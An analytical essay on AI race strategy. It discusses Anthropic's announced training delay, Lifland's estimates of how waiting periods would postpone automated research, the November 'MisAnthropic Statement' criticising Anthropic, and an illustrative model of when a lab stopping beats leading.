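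Anthropic has taken some smaller steps alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will try a 14-day waiting period for models that advance the frontier. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These steps are stronger signals than the statements of support that rival chief executives made in September, because Anthropic gives up more to take them.

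The delay may change less than its length suggests. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) how far each measure would push back two milestones. At the first, AI fully automates AI research, and at the second, it can do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
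|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These median estimates are highly uncertain and assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout the rapid phase of AI progress. By contrast, Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so its scientists can keep improving their methods while the training run is delayed. A delay can still be useful if the company uses it to protect the weights, because that lowers the company's own risk even if powerful AI arrives on almost the same date.

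Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI doing some of the work. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so it probably can't get the risk that low without an agreement.

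His group would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if that failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. This is much like Irving's conditional pause, with a country in place of a company. A country has the advantage that it can bind all its own developers at once and sign a treaty. Amodei also wants cooperation with China and welcomes a new hotline for reporting AI incidents, but he would pursue that cooperation while American companies continue to build AI.

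Mowshowitz also argues against Amodei that if responsible practice at the best company is still far from adequate, encouraging competitors to match it doesn't make up for encouraging them to race. He says Amodei has to believe that careful management can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify the strategy. The belief may still be true, but Amodei's need for it is a good reason to want evidence from people whose company doesn't depend on it.

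### What the November statement claims

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They urge people to reject what they call a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition.

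In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organisers object to the February policy change and also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

The signatories distrust Anthropic but disagree about what it should do. They include Irving; Nate Soares, an author who wants all developers to stop; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some also have business interests in AI, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. So the statement is good evidence of widespread distrust, but not of support for stopping unilaterally.

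It also answers a different question from the one Amodei asks. A company can pose too much risk itself and still make the world safer than it would otherwise be. Amodei's essay, published twelve days later, defends Anthropic on the second point. He writes that the company has made many mistakes but has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. The signatories don't call for a comparison with a world without Anthropic, and Amodei's list of sacrifices doesn't provide one. The signatories' charge about power is harder for him to answer in this way, because the safety of Anthropic's models would not justify using its lead to dominate others.

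### When stopping beats leading

Suppose A has to choose between leading and stopping. Let L be the chance of survival if it leads, F the chance if it stops and the others follow, and N the chance if it stops and nobody follows. If q is the chance that they follow, stopping gives

qF + (1 − q)N

If F is greater than N, stopping is better than leading when

q > (L − N)/(F − N)

These numbers are illustrative. If A leads, it cuts its own risk to 10%, and its methods and defences lower B's risk to 15% and C's to 20%. The chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or 61.2%. If A stops and nobody follows, its own risk is zero, but B and C become more reckless and their risks rise to 25% and 35%. The chance of survival is then 48.8%. If A stops and the others follow, all three work on safety for a while and then resume development with risks of 5%, 10% and 15%. The chance of survival is then 72.7%.

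Stopping is then better only if the chance that the others follow is above 52%. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | L | N | F | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 61.2% | 48.8% | 72.7% | 52% |
| B and C don't react if A stops alone | 61.2% | 56.0% | 72.7% | 31% |
| The plan to make B and C safer works one time in three | 54.0% | 48.8% | 72.7% | 22% |
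| Leading never makes B and C safer | 50.4% | 48.8% | 72.7% | 7% |
| The joint pause lasts long enough to raise survival to 95% | 61.2% | 48.8% | 95.0% | 27% |
| A resumes if nobody follows | 61.2% | 59.0% | 72.7% | 16% |

The second row may be more realistic than the first. In Gan's race model, rivals slow down slightly when A does, and one developer's restraint brings 27% of the benefit of a common rule. The fifth row is closer to Lifland's view that a long slowdown is worth far more than a short one.

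The last row represents Irving's proposal. A loses part of its lead during the pause, so after it resumes, it can lower B's risk only to 16% and C's only to 22%. But a failed pause lowers the chance of survival by about two percentage points instead of twelve, so A can justify trying one with a much smaller chance of success. This advantage shrinks if rivals wait because they expect A to resume, since q would then be lower for a conditional pause than for a permanent one.

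Alexander could fairly object that a company can campaign for a joint pause while it leads. If leading had a 20% chance of producing that pause, the chance that stopping would produce it would have to be 62% rather than 52% for a permanent stop to break even, and 33% rather than 16% for a conditional one. To justify stopping, a company therefore has to show that it would persuade other developers more effectively by stopping than by campaigning while it continues to develop AI.

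Nobody has good evidence about the value of q. Rival chief executives endorsed a slower pace within hours of Amodei's September essay, but endorsing a slower pace is much easier than stopping. Anthropic's training delay will be a small test. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind postponed a training run and gave Anthropic's delay as the reason, the estimate of q for American companies should rise. That would be much weaker evidence about whether Chinese developers would follow.
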